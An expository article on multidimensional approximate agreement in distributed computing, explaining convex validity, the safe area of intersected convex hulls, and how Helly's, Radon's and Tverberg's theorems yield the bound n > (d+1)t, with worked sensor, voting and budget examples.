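# Convex validity in multidimensional approximate agreement: Helly's theorem, intersections of convex hulls and the t < n/(d+1) bound

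## The agreement problem and its one-dimensional solution

In multidimensional approximate agreement, a problem in distributed computing, several computers each start with a point in d-dimensional space, exchange messages, and choose a final point. The final points must be close together and stay within the region that the starting points span. This is difficult because some of the computers may malfunction or send false information. The one-dimensional version, in which each computer starts with a single number, has a short solution from the 1980s, and much of the multidimensional theory is an effort to extend it.

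### Parties, faults and networks

There are n parties, also called processes, nodes or agents. Up to t of them are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave arbitrarily, for example by falling silent, sending nonsense or coordinating with each other. The rest are honest and follow the protocol. Everyone knows n and t, but no honest party knows which parties are Byzantine. In a crash, a milder fault, a party just stops.

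In *Communication-Optimal Convex Agreement*, Ghinea, Liu-Zhang and Wattenhofer give the example of sensors in a cooling room that have to agree on a temperature. Working sensors differ a little, reading anything from −10.05 °C to −10.03 °C, while a broken one may report +100 °C. A person would find +100 °C absurd, but −10.07 °C looks plausible, and the sensors have no other thermometer to check that reading against.

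In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time, so the parties can work in rounds in which everyone sends messages, receives them and computes. A party that sends nothing in a round must be faulty. In an asynchronous network, every message eventually arrives, but the delay has no limit, so a missing message doesn't show that its sender is faulty. In both models, each pair of parties has a direct link, and a receiver knows who sent each message.

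A Byzantine party can also equivocate, that is, send different values to different parties in the same round. Digital signatures can expose this. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) describes a scheme in which the sender attaches to each message a code that any receiver can verify and no other party can forge. If two honest parties compare messages from the same round and find different values signed by the same sender, they have proof of equivocation. Without signatures, a party who hears that the sender gave someone else a different value cannot tell whether the sender equivocated or the informant is lying.

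Protocols often package these defences into a broadcast tool. Byzantine broadcast ensures that all honest parties accept the same value from a sender, and that this is the sender's own value if the sender is honest. Consistent broadcast is weaker. An honest sender's value still reaches every honest party, and no two honest parties accept different values from the same sender, but if the sender is Byzantine, some honest parties may accept a value while others accept none. Neither tool ensures that the value is true, so a broken sensor can still broadcast +100 °C to every party.

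### Exact and approximate agreement

Exact agreement requires all honest parties to output the same value. They could satisfy this by always outputting zero, whatever their inputs, so every version of the problem adds a validity condition. The usual condition for Byzantine agreement only requires that if all honest parties start with the same value, they output it. The honest readings in the cooling room differ slightly, so this condition never applies, and Ghinea and colleagues point out that the sensors could agree on +100 °C without violating it.

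Approximate agreement loosens the agreement requirement and tightens validity. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues defined it in their 1986 paper *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, with clock synchronisation and sensor readings in mind. For a distance ε > 0 chosen beforehand, any two honest outputs must lie within ε of each other, and every honest output must lie between the smallest and the largest honest input. Every honest party must also eventually stop.

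In a synchronous network, parties can reach exact agreement instead of settling for approximately equal outputs. Each party can send its input by Byzantine broadcast, after which all honest parties hold the same n values and can apply the same function to them. The drawback is the number of rounds this can take. Dolev and Strong proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement in t or fewer rounds, with or without signatures, and that t+1 rounds are enough when signatures are available. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, gives a version of the lower bound in which faulty parties can only crash. Randomised protocols finish in a constant number of rounds on average, but unlucky runs can still take t+1 rounds. With four parties and t = 1, t+1 is only two rounds, but with 301 parties and t = 100 it is 101.

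In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement in an asynchronous network if even one party may crash. They first show that some starting state leaves both decisions possible. They then show that from any such open state one can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and reach another open state. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and nobody decides. The underlying difficulty is that a crashed party looks exactly like a slow one. Approximate agreement avoids this impossibility because the parties can bring their values gradually closer until the gap is small enough, without a final jump from "undecided" to "decided".

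### Trimming on the real line

In each round of Dolev and colleagues' synchronous method, every party sends its current value to all parties, including itself, and collects n values, using an arbitrary default for any sender that stayed silent. It then deletes the t lowest and t highest values and takes an average of the rest as its new value.

Suppose there are four sensors and t = 1. A, B and C are honest and read 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 °C, while D is Byzantine and sends different values to different parties. Since n = 4, each party keeps two values and averages them.

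| Round | Sensor | Value held | Value received from D | Values kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.0 | −40 | 2.0, 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4, 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | C | 2.8 | 100 | 2.4, 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | A | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2, 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4, 2.5 | 2.45 |
| 2 | C | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.5 |

The gap between the honest sensors shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. D's extreme false values in round 1 do the same harm as its plausible ones in round 2, because A discards −40 and C discards 100 immediately. The extreme values only let D influence which honest value is discarded along with its own.

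A counting argument shows that the result stays in the honest range. Suppose a party kept a value lower than every honest value. The t values it deleted from the bottom are at least as low, so it received t+1 values below every honest value. All of these must have come from dishonest parties, but there are at most t of those. The same argument works at the top. The average of numbers in an interval also lies in that interval, so each new value is in the range of the previous honest values and, by induction, in the range of the original honest inputs.

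For the halving, let the honest values be a ≤ b ≤ c. Every honest party receives all three, plus a fourth value x that may differ from party to party. If x is at most a, the party keeps a and b. If x is at least c, it keeps b and c. If x is in between, it keeps b and x. In every case the party keeps b and some number between a and c, so the averages computed by two honest parties differ by at most (c − a)/2.

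No rule of this kind does better in a single round. Suppose a party must compute its new value from the four numbers it receives and must tolerate one liar. On 0, 0, 0, 1 it has to return 0, because the 1 may be the lie, and on 0, 1, 1, 1 it has to return 1. On 0, 0, 1, 1 it returns some y, which is at least 1/2 away from 0 or from 1. For some honest inputs, a liar who sends 0 to one honest party and 1 to another can make their new values differ by the larger of these two distances. Dolev and colleagues prove the general version with a longer chain of inputs.

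When t ≥ 2, Dolev and colleagues average only some of the n − 2t values that survive trimming. They sort these values and select the smallest and every t-th one after it. This selects c = ⌊(n − 2t − 1)/t⌋ + 1 values, which is at least 2 whenever n ≥ 3t+1, and the honest spread shrinks by a factor of at least c per round. Averaging all the surviving values can be slower. Let n = 7 and t = 2, with honest values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. If both liars send 0 to one party, it keeps 0, 0, 0 and gets an average of 0. If they send 1 to another, it keeps 0, 1, 1 and gets 2/3, so the gap shrinks by only a third. Selecting every second value gives 0 and 1/2 instead. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of approximate agreement, Ghinea and Liu-Zhang describe the method with the plain average and say that it halves the range, which is true for t = 1 but, as this example shows, not for t = 2.

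The parties still need to know when to stop. Each one takes the range of the values it received in round 1, which covers all the honest inputs, and works out how many c-fold reductions bring its width down to ε. With ε = 0.05, sensor B received values spanning 0.8 and plans four rounds. A received −40 and plans ten, and C received 100 and plans eleven. Even the shortest plan is long enough to bring the honest values within ε of each other. B stops after four rounds and marks its last message as final. The others keep using that value until their own plans run out, and the honest spread cannot grow in the meantime. As Ghinea and Liu-Zhang note, D's lies in round 1 determine how long A and C keep running. Abraham, Amit and Dolev later fixed this weakness with a preliminary exchange that confines the estimates to the honest range.

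If the honest inputs are 0.8 apart, four rounds are enough both for four parties with t = 1 and for 301 parties with t = 100, since c is 2 in both cases. The advantage of approximate agreement in a synchronous network is that the number of rounds depends on the ratio of the initial spread to ε and not directly on t.

### How many liars the line can bear

Without signatures, approximate agreement on the line is possible exactly when t < n/3. Taking the median fails, for example, when one of three parties is Byzantine. If A starts with 2.0 and C with 2.8, the Byzantine party can send each of them that party's own value. A then holds 2.0, 2.0 and 2.8 and keeps 2.0, while C holds 2.0, 2.8 and 2.8 and keeps 2.8. The Byzantine party can repeat this every round, so the two values never get closer. No other protocol works either, because the impossibility proof for exact agreement at t ≥ n/3 extends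 to approximate agreement.

Signatures raise the limit to t < n/2 in a synchronous network. The parties now exchange values by consistent broadcast and adapt the trimming to the number of values they accept. All the honest values arrive, so a party that has accepted n − t + k values knows that at most k of them are Byzantine, and it deletes only the k lowest and the k highest. Its new value is the midpoint between the lowest and highest remaining values. In the three-party case, the Byzantine party can no longer get A and C to accept different values from it, so its best attempt is to have A accept 2.0 while C accepts nothing from it. A deletes one value from each end and stays at 2.0. C has only the two honest values, deletes nothing, and moves to 2.4, which halves the gap between A and C.

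Beyond that, validity itself prevents agreement. Suppose two sensors read 2.0 and two read 2.8, with t = 2. Each pair must allow for the other two both lying, so its only safe output is its own reading. If all four are honest, their outputs are 0.8 apart, even with cryptography.

In asynchronous networks, the limit is t < n/3 even with signatures. Dolev and colleagues' asynchronous protocol needed n ≥ 5t+1. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) credits Abraham, Amit and Dolev with reducing this to n ≥ 3t+1.

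### Convex combinations and convex hulls

On a line, an output is valid if it lies between the smallest and largest honest inputs. Points in a plane or in space have no smallest or largest, so the standard replacement for "between" is the convex hull. The convex hull of points x₁, …, xₖ is the set of all their convex combinations, which are weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. For numbers on a line, the convex hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest.

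For three points in the plane that do not lie on one line, the convex hull is the triangle with those points as corners, including its interior. If the corners are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give the point (1, 1), which lies inside. Weights of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 give (2, 2), the middle of the longest side, and putting all the weight on one corner gives that corner. To reach (3, 3), the second and third weights would both have to be 3/4 and the first would have to be −1/2, so (3, 3) lies outside the triangle.

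## What convex validity requires in several dimensions

With the convex hull in place of the interval, approximate agreement carries over to d dimensions almost word for word. Each party starts with a point in d-dimensional space, and everyone knows a distance ε > 0. A protocol must then guarantee three conditions, whichever parties are Byzantine, as long as there are at most t of them:

- ε-agreement: any two honest outputs lie within ε of each other.
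- Convex validity: every honest output lies in the convex hull of the honest inputs.
- Termination: every honest party outputs a point after a finite time.

Vaidya and Garg published this definition in 2013, along with an exact version in which all honest outputs must be identical. Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy arrived at it independently, according to Mendes's doctoral thesis, *Byzantine Computability and Combinatorial Topology* (2016).

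Any two of agreement, convex validity and termination are easy to meet without the third. Parties that always output the origin agree and terminate. Parties that output their own inputs satisfy validity and terminate, and parties that never output anything violate neither agreement nor validity. Convex validity depends on the honest parties' inputs, not on the values they hold in later rounds. No party can check it directly, because none knows which others are honest.

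### Three ways to measure ε

Papers define "within ε" differently. Vaidya and Garg require outputs to differ by at most ε in each coordinate. Mendes uses Euclidean distance, as does *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026). *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) instead requires all honest outputs to fit in one ball of radius ε.

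In the slides of a talk, Vaidya and Garg show two parties that output (0.3, 0.4) and (0.28, 0.43) with ε = 0.04. The largest coordinate difference is 0.03, the Euclidean distance is about 0.036, and the smallest ball around both points has a radius of about 0.018, so the pair passes all three tests. With ε = 0.03 it would fail only the Euclidean test, and with ε = 0.02 it would pass only Melnyk's test, which uses the ball's radius.

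Converting between the measures takes little extra work. If no coordinate differs by more than ε, the Euclidean distance is at most ε√d, or 10ε in 100 dimensions. Points in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart. In the other direction, by Jung's theorem, any set of points that are pairwise at most ε apart fits in a ball of radius ε√(d/(2d+2)), which is always less than 0.71ε. Melnyk's protocol needs only two more rounds to meet the Euclidean version, because each round shrinks the radius by a factor of √2. Xiang and Vaidya (2016) note in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* that the choice of distance does not affect how many parties the problem needs. A protocol that works for every ε can run with a smaller one.

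### Why one coordinate at a time fails

Running the one-dimensional protocol separately on each of the d coordinates does not guarantee convex validity. Vaidya and Garg give a counterexample with four parties, one of them Byzantine. The honest inputs are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and the parties may end up at (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each coordinate of that point lies in the range of the honest values, from 1/6 to 2/3, so each of the three runs is valid. But the point lies outside the convex hull of the honest inputs, because the coordinates of any weighted average of those inputs sum to 1, while the coordinates of the outcome sum to 1/2. If the inputs are probability vectors, the parties have agreed on something that is not a probability vector.

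The trimming method of Dolev and colleagues produces this result. Suppose the Byzantine party sends (0, 0, 0) to everyone. In the first coordinate, each honest party then has the values 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, deletes the lowest and the highest, and averages the other two to get 1/6. The same happens in the second and third coordinates. After one round, all three honest parties agree on (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which is outside the hull. If the Byzantine party sends (1, 1, 1) instead, they all move to (5/12, 5/12, 5/12), whose coordinates sum to 5/4.

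The method fails because a convex combination uses one set of weights for all coordinates. Here the 1/6 in the first coordinate comes from the second and third parties, the 1/6 in the second from the first and third, and the 1/6 in the third from the first and second, so no single set of weights gives all three.

Rescaling the outcome so that its coordinates sum to 1 doesn't repair it in general, though it does here because (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is the centre of the honest triangle. Suppose each party votes by dividing a total weight of 1 among the options a, b and c. The three honest votes are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), so every honest voter prefers c to a. The Byzantine party puts all its weight on a, which is a legal vote.

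| Option | Honest votes | Byzantine vote | Values kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 |

The result ranks a above c, against the unanimous preference of the honest voters, and rescaling leaves that order as it is.

### Box validity

The coordinate method does guarantee a weaker condition, box validity, which requires every honest output to lie in the smallest axis-parallel box that contains all the honest inputs. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) calls this box the trusted box. A point is in the box if each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among the honest inputs. Xiang and Vaidya point out that n ≥ 3t+1 parties are enough for box validity in any number of dimensions.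 According to Melnyk, the coordinate method is also efficient and halves the spread in every round.

Box validity allows outputs outside the convex hull of the honest inputs. For example, if the honest inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), their convex hull is the diagonal segment between them, while their box is the whole unit square. The corner (1, 0) satisfies box validity, although it is about 0.71 away from the nearest point of the hull, half the distance between the two inputs. In d dimensions, the hull of (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1) is still a segment, but the box is a cube with 2^d corners, and every corner except the two inputs takes some coordinates from one input and the rest from the other.

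The box also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs along the diagonal, gives both inputs the same coordinate on the other axis. The box then shrinks to the segment between the inputs, and the point originally at (1, 0) is no longer valid. Robots agreeing on a meeting place would therefore get a different guarantee depending on how their axes are oriented.

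The convex hull does not depend on the choice of axes, and a point lies in the hull exactly when it lies in the box for every choice of axes. If a point is outside the hull, some line (in space, some plane) separates it from the hull, and the box with one axis perpendicular to that line or plane excludes the point. Convex validity is therefore equivalent to one-dimensional validity in every direction.

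### What the condition buys

A constraint is convex if, whenever two points satisfy it, every point on the segment between them does too. If all honest inputs satisfy a convex constraint, so does every point in their convex hull, because one can build any weighted average by combining two points at a time. A protocol with convex validity therefore preserves every convex constraint that the honest inputs satisfy, even one that nobody knew about or wrote into the protocol. No weaker condition guarantees this, because lying in the hull is itself a convex constraint that all honest inputs satisfy and any output outside the hull violates.

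Vaidya and Garg apply convex validity to optimisation, where the feasible solutions, those that obey all the problem's rules, often form a convex set. Suppose each party proposes a way to divide a budget among five projects, and the rules are that the amounts must total 100 and each project must get at least 10. If every honest proposal obeys both rules, convex validity ensures that the agreed division does too. With the coordinate method, each project's amount would be within the range of the honest proposals, but the total could exceed 100.

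Mendes suggests the example of robots that must gather at nearly the same place while some of them malfunction. If the honest robots start inside a convex region of safe ground, convex validity keeps their destinations and the straight paths to them inside that region. If the safe ground is not convex, a valid meeting point may be unsafe, such as in a pond that lies between honest robots.

Mendes's other example is voting with weights, as in the table above. If every honest voter gives c more weight than a, so does any convex combination of their votes, because "c has more weight than a" is a convex constraint. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2024), in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, warn that convex validity makes no sense if the parties just number the candidates. The number 2 lies between 1 and 3, but voters split between candidates 1 and 3 have expressed no support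 for candidate 2. Mendes's version avoids this by giving each option its own axis, which makes averages of votes meaningful.

Dufay, Ghinea and Paramonov (2026), in *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication*, add the applications of reporting prices to blockchains, combining readings from several sensors, and combining model updates in machine learning. In each case, honest inputs differ slightly, and the result should still be a mixture of them.

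### Stronger and weaker conditions

Byzantine agreement usually requires strong validity, meaning that if all honest parties start with the same value, they must output it. In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) contrast this with weak validity, which imposes the same requirement only when no party is faulty. Constantinescu and colleagues explain that strong validity is enough for yes-or-no decisions because, if the honest inputs differ, each answer was proposed by some honest party. This reasoning fails for measurements, which have far more than two possible values. The cooling-room sensors, for example, could agree on +100 °C.

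A stricter alternative, honest-input validity, requires every output to be the input of some honest party. Constantinescu and colleagues note that this is impossible when there are many more possible inputs than parties. In approximate agreement, suppose that all parties are honest and their inputs are all more than ε apart. The outputs must be inputs and lie within ε of each other, so every party must output the same input, say that of party P. Now suppose instead that P is Byzantine, made up its input and otherwise followed the protocol. The other parties see the same messages, so they output the same point, which is not the input of any honest party. Convex validity avoids this problem because it also allows outputs that were nobody's input.

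The following table tests four possible outputs when the honest inputs are at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Output | Honest-input validity | Convex validity | Box validity | Strong validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (1/2, 1/2) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | no | no | yes | yes |
| (9, 9) | no | no | no | yes |

Each condition implies those to its right. Strong validity accepts even (9, 9) because the two honest inputs are not equal.

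### Hard cases

If the honest inputs lie on a line in the plane, their hull is a line segment, and every honest output must lie on that segment. The tolerance ε does not relax this requirement, because it limits the distance between honest outputs, not their distance from the hull.

Some methods that resist outliers violate convex validity. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs. It places t+1 parties at (0, 0), t at (1, 0) and t at (0, 1). For large t, the geometric median is close to (0.21, 0.21). If the parties at either (1, 0) or (0, 1) are Byzantine, the honest inputs all lie on one axis, and the median is outside their convex hull.

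Cambus and colleagues conclude that convex validity is often too strict for federated learning, in which many clients jointly train a machine-learning model without sharing their data, because an output slightly outside the hull may still be useful. This objection is fair when a close output is good enough, but it is weaker when the line represents a rule that must hold exactly, such as a balanced budget.

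If all honest inputs are equal, their convex hull is a single point. Every honest party must then output exactly that point, whatever the Byzantine parties send, so the honest parties reach exact rather than approximate agreement.

A valid output can also be far from most honest inputs. Suppose n = 10 and t = 2, seven honest parties start at (0, 0), one starts at (10, 0), and both Byzantine parties claim (10, 0). The output (10, 0) is valid because it is a corner of the honest hull, but it is at distance 10 from seven of the eight honest inputs. As Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues point out in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025), convex validity alone does not keep an output near the honest average.

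The one honest party at (10, 0) could not have this effect without the Byzantine parties' support. If the other nine parties all held (0, 0), they would have to output (0, 0), because the tenth might be Byzantine, and then all the honest inputs would be equal. The same reasoning applies to a miscalibrated sensor that follows the protocol but starts with a wrong reading. One can count it as honest, which extends the hull to include its reading, or as Byzantine, which uses one of the t faults. If there are at most t faults including the sensor, the protocol must satisfy convex validity either way.

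## Helly's theorem and the intersection of convex hulls

On a line, a party guards against t liars by deleting the t lowest and the t highest values. This rule has no direct counterpart in the plane, and Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint* that sorting the points by distance does not work. In the multidimensional protocols, a party instead keeps all the points it receives and limits where its new point may lie.

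### The safe area

Suppose a party holds n points, one from each party including itself. At least n − t of them come from honest parties, but the party doesn't know which. It can list every group of n − t points, and at least one of these groups comes entirely from honest parties. Any point in the convex hull of every group therefore lies in the convex hull of the honest parties' points.

The safe area is the intersection of the convex hulls of all groups of n − t points. With four points and t = 1 there are four groups of three, and with seven points and t = 2 there are 21 groups of five. If several parties send the same point, each copy counts separately. Mendes calls this set the "safe area", Vaidya and Garg write it as Γ(Y), and Yan, Mo and colleagues (2019) call it the safe kernel in *A "Safe Kernel" Approach for Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus*.

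Every point of the safe area satisfies convex validity. Let S be any n − t honest points. Since S is one of the groups, the safe area lies in the hull of S. That hull lies in the hull of all the honest points, because a weighted average of the points in S is also a weighted average of all the honest points, with weight 0 on those outside S. In later rounds, the honest points are the values that honest parties currently hold. If every honest party always moves to a point in its safe area, the same induction as on the line shows that all honest values stay in the hull of the honest inputs.

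A party may hold fewer than n points because some Byzantine parties sent nothing. As on the line, a party in a synchronous network that holds n − t + k points knows that at most k of them are Byzantine. Dufay and colleagues still use groups of n − t points, so each group omits only k points. If t Byzantine parties stay silent, then k = 0, there is only one group, and the safe area is the whole convex hull of the honest points.

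According to Melnyk, a party has to choose a point in the safe area to satisfy convex validity. One small exception is that a party knows it is honest, so it could ignore the groups that omit its own point, which may leave it a larger region. Vaidya and Garg explain, for t = 1, why this doesn't help when all outputs must be identical. Suppose all n parties are honest but do not know that the others are. Each party then needs the output to lie in the hull of every group that includes that party. Every group includes at least one party, so an output that is acceptable to all of them lies in the safe area.

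### Radon's theorem

The proof that the safe area contains at least one point uses Helly's theorem, which follows from a theorem that Johann Radon published in 1921. Radon proved that one can split any d + 2 points in d-dimensional space into two groups whose convex hulls share a point, now called a Radon point. For example, on a line, the middle of three points lies between the other two. In the plane, either one of the four points lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross.

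For the proof, let m = d + 2, call the points x₁, …, xₘ, and look for numbers a₁, …, aₘ, not all zero, such that

a₁ + … + aₘ = 0 and a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ = 0.

The second condition must hold in each coordinate, so it gives d equations. Together with the first, that makes d + 1 equations in d + 2 unknowns. The equations all have zero on the right-hand side and there are more unknowns than equations, so the system has a nonzero solution.

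Since the numbers sum to 0 and are not all zero, some are positive and some are negative. The points with positive numbers form one group and the remaining points form the other. Let A be the sum of the positive numbers, so the other numbers sum to −A. Moving the second group's terms to the other side of the second equation and dividing by A leaves a weighted average of the first group on the left and a weighted average of the second on the right. These averages are the same point, so it lies in both hulls.

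For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), the numbers 3, −2, −2 and 1 solve the equations. This gives

3·(0, 0) + 1·(2, 2) = 2·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1),

and dividing by 4 gives (1/2, 1/2) on both sides, which is where the diagonals of this quadrilateral cross.

### Helly's theorem

Eduard Helly found his theorem in 1913 but published it only in 1923. It concerns a finite family of at least d + 1 convex sets in d-dimensional space. If every d + 1 of the sets share a point, then all of them share a point.

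On a line, d + 1 = 2, so by Helly's theorem, finitely many intervals have a point in common if every two of them overlap. For example, suppose each visitor to a museum stays for one stretch of time, and every two visitors are there together at some moment. Then the last visitor arrives before anyone leaves, so everyone is in the museum from that arrival until the first departure.

The main idea of the proof appears in the case of d + 2 sets. In the plane, let K₁, K₂, K₃ and K₄ be convex sets, every three of which share a point. For each j, choose a point xⱼ that lies in every set except possibly Kⱼ, so that x₁, for example, lies in K₂, K₃ and K₄. By Radon's theorem, which also holds if some of the points coincide, we can split the four points into two groups whose convex hulls share a point p.

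This p lies in all four sets. Of the four chosen points, only x₁ may lie outside K₁, and x₁ belongs to just one of the two groups, so the other group lies entirely in K₁. Since K₁ is convex, it also contains the hull of that group, which contains p. The same argument works for K₂, K₃ and K₄, and for d + 2 sets in any dimension d.

If every three of five convex sets in the plane share a point, then by the four-set case every four of them do too. Replacing two of the sets with their intersection, which is also convex, leaves four sets. Any three of these come from at most four of the original sets, so they share a point, and the four-set case then gives a point common to all five. A larger family can be reduced to four sets by repeating this merging step.

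The number d + 1 is the smallest that works in Helly's theorem. In the plane, every two sides of a triangle meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three sides, so checking convex sets in pairs is not enough. In three dimensions, every three faces of a tetrahedron meet at a corner, but no point lies on all four. This smallest number is called the Helly number of the space, and Dufay and colleagues state their results in terms of it.

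### Why the safe area contains a point

Suppose n > (d+1)t and take any d + 1 of the groups of n − t points. Each group omits t points, so together they omit at most (d+1)t, which is less than n. At least one of the n points therefore belongs to all d + 1 groups and lies in all of their hulls. Since every d + 1 hulls share a point, Helly's theorem implies that all the hulls have a common point. Mendes gives this proof, and Yan and colleagues also derive the result from Helly's theorem.

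Consider seven points in the plane with t = 2, which gives 21 groups of five points. Any three groups together omit at most six points, so they share at least one, but which one depends on the groups. The three groups that omit points 1 and 2, points 3 and 4, and points 5 and 6, respectively, share only point 7, while those that omit 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7 share only point 1. None of the seven points belongs to all 21 groups, since six groups omit any given point. Helly's theorem still guarantees a location that lies in the convex hulls of all 21 groups, though it may be one that no party sent.

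The counting argument also works when a party holds only n − t + k points and each group omits k of them. Any d + 1 groups then omit at most (d+1)k points, which is less than n − t + k whenever n − t > dk. Since k is at most t, the condition n > (d+1)t is enough, so Byzantine parties cannot make the safe area empty by staying silent.

The condition n > (d+1)t guarantees a nonempty safe area for every arrangement of the points. With fewer points, whether the safe area is empty depends on the arrangement. For three points on a line in the plane and t = 1, the safe area is the middle point. If the three points are instead the corners of a triangle, the convex hulls of the pairs are the triangle's sides, which have no point in common, so the safe area is empty. In every dimension d, some arrangement of n = (d+1)t points has an empty safe area.

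### Examples in the plane

Let n = 4 and t = 1. The honest points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a liar claims to be at (M, M). If M is at least 1/2, the liar's point lies on or beyond the long side of the honest triangle. The following table shows the result of intersecting the four hulls one after another.

| Omitted point | Hull of the other three | Intersection so far |
|---|---|---|
| (M, M) | the honest triangle | the honest triangle |
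| (0, 0) | on or above the line x + y = 1 | the side from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | on or above the line y = x | the half of that side from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2) |
| (0, 1) | on or below the line y = x | the point (1/2, 1/2) |

The safe area is therefore the single point (1/2, 1/2) for every M ≥ 1/2. A claim of (1000, 1000) has the same effect as a claim of (1/2, 1/2).

If 0 < M < 1/2, the liar's point lies inside the honest triangle. The three groups that include it form smaller triangles that divide up the honest triangle and have only (M, M) in common, so the safe area is that single point. The same is true for M = 0, when the liar copies the honest party at (0, 0). The liar can place the safe point anywhere inside the honest triangle, but never outside it.

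A non-empty safe area ensures validity but not agreement. If the liar sends (0, 0) to one honest party and (1, 1) to another, their safe areas are {(0, 0)} and {(1/2, 1/2)}. Both points are valid, but the safe areas don't overlap. The protocol has to deal with this separately, for example by using broadcast to stop the liar from equivocating.

The safe area also avoids the bad result in the weighted vote among options a, b and c, where the coordinate method ranked a above c although every honest voter preferred c. Votes have three coordinates, but if the parties reject any vote whose weights do not sum to 1, the remaining votes lie in a plane. Then d = 2, and four voters can tolerate one Byzantine voter. The honest votes (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) lie in that order on a line, so their hull is the segment from the first to the third. The Byzantine vote (1, 0, 0) lies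 off the line. The hull of the group without the third honest vote contains only the part of the segment between the first two, and the hull of the group without the first contains only the part between the last two. The safe area is therefore the single point (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which ranks c above a.

With five parties and t = 1, the safe area can be a region with an interior, as both Mendes and Yan and colleagues illustrate with five points in the plane. Suppose the points are the corners of a regular pentagon. Omitting one corner cuts off the triangle formed by that corner and its two neighbours. Cutting off all five triangles leaves a smaller pentagon in the middle, with about 15% of the original area. Whichever party is lying, the hull of the other four points contains this smaller pentagon.

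### A second proof from Tverberg's theorem

The two groups that defined the problem in 2013 both arrived at the safe area. To prove that it is not empty, Mendes and Herlihy used Helly's theorem, while Vaidya and Garg used a theorem that Helge Tverberg published in 1966. Tverberg proved that any (d+1)t + 1 points in d-dimensional space can be split into t + 1 groups whose convex hulls all share a point, now called a Tverberg point.

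For t = 1, Tverberg's theorem is Radon's theorem. On a line, Tverberg's theorem concerns 2t + 1 numbers and is easy to check. We can pair the lowest number with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on, which leaves the median in a group by itself. The median lies between the two numbers of each pair, so it is a Tverberg point.

If n ≥ (d+1)t + 1, the theorem lets us split the points into t + 1 such groups. Any points beyond the first (d+1)t + 1 can go in any group, since adding points never shrinks a hull. Any choice of n − t points omits t points, which come from at most t of the t + 1 groups, so at least one group is complete. The hull of the chosen points therefore contains the hull of that group, including the Tverberg point. Since this holds for every choice, the Tverberg point lies in the safe area.

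Vaidya and Garg illustrate this with the seven corners of a heptagon and t = 2. They split the corners into three groups, one forming a triangle and two forming line segments, and the three hulls meet at a single point. At most two of the seven parties are lying, so at least one group is entirely honest, and the common point lies in that group's hull.

Not every point of the safe area is a Tverberg point. In a regular heptagon with t = 2, the safe area is the small heptagon enclosed by the seven longest diagonals. Every Tverberg point of a partition into three groups is a crossing of two segments between vertices, so there are only finitely many, whereas the small heptagon contains infinitely many points.

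The Helly proof shows that a safe point exists but does not identify one. A Tverberg partition gives a specific point and a short proof that it is safe, but finding such a partition can take a lot of computation. For this reason, *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) works with intersections of hulls.

### Depth and centerpoints

One can also describe the safe area without listing groups. A closed half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane (a line in the plane, a plane in space), including the hyperplane itself. The depth of a point p is the smallest number of the given points in any closed half-space containing p. A point is in the safe area exactly when its depth is at least t + 1.

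Suppose first that p is not in the safe area. Then the hull of some n − t points does not contain p, and a hyperplane separates p from this hull. The closed half-space on p's side whose boundary is parallel to this hyperplane and passes through p contains none of these n − t points. It can contain only the other t points, so the depth of p is at most t.

Now suppose that the depth of p is at most t. Then some closed half-space contains p and at most t of the points, so at least n − t points lie outside it. The hull of any n − t of those points also lies outside the half-space, so it does not contain p, and p is not in the safe area.

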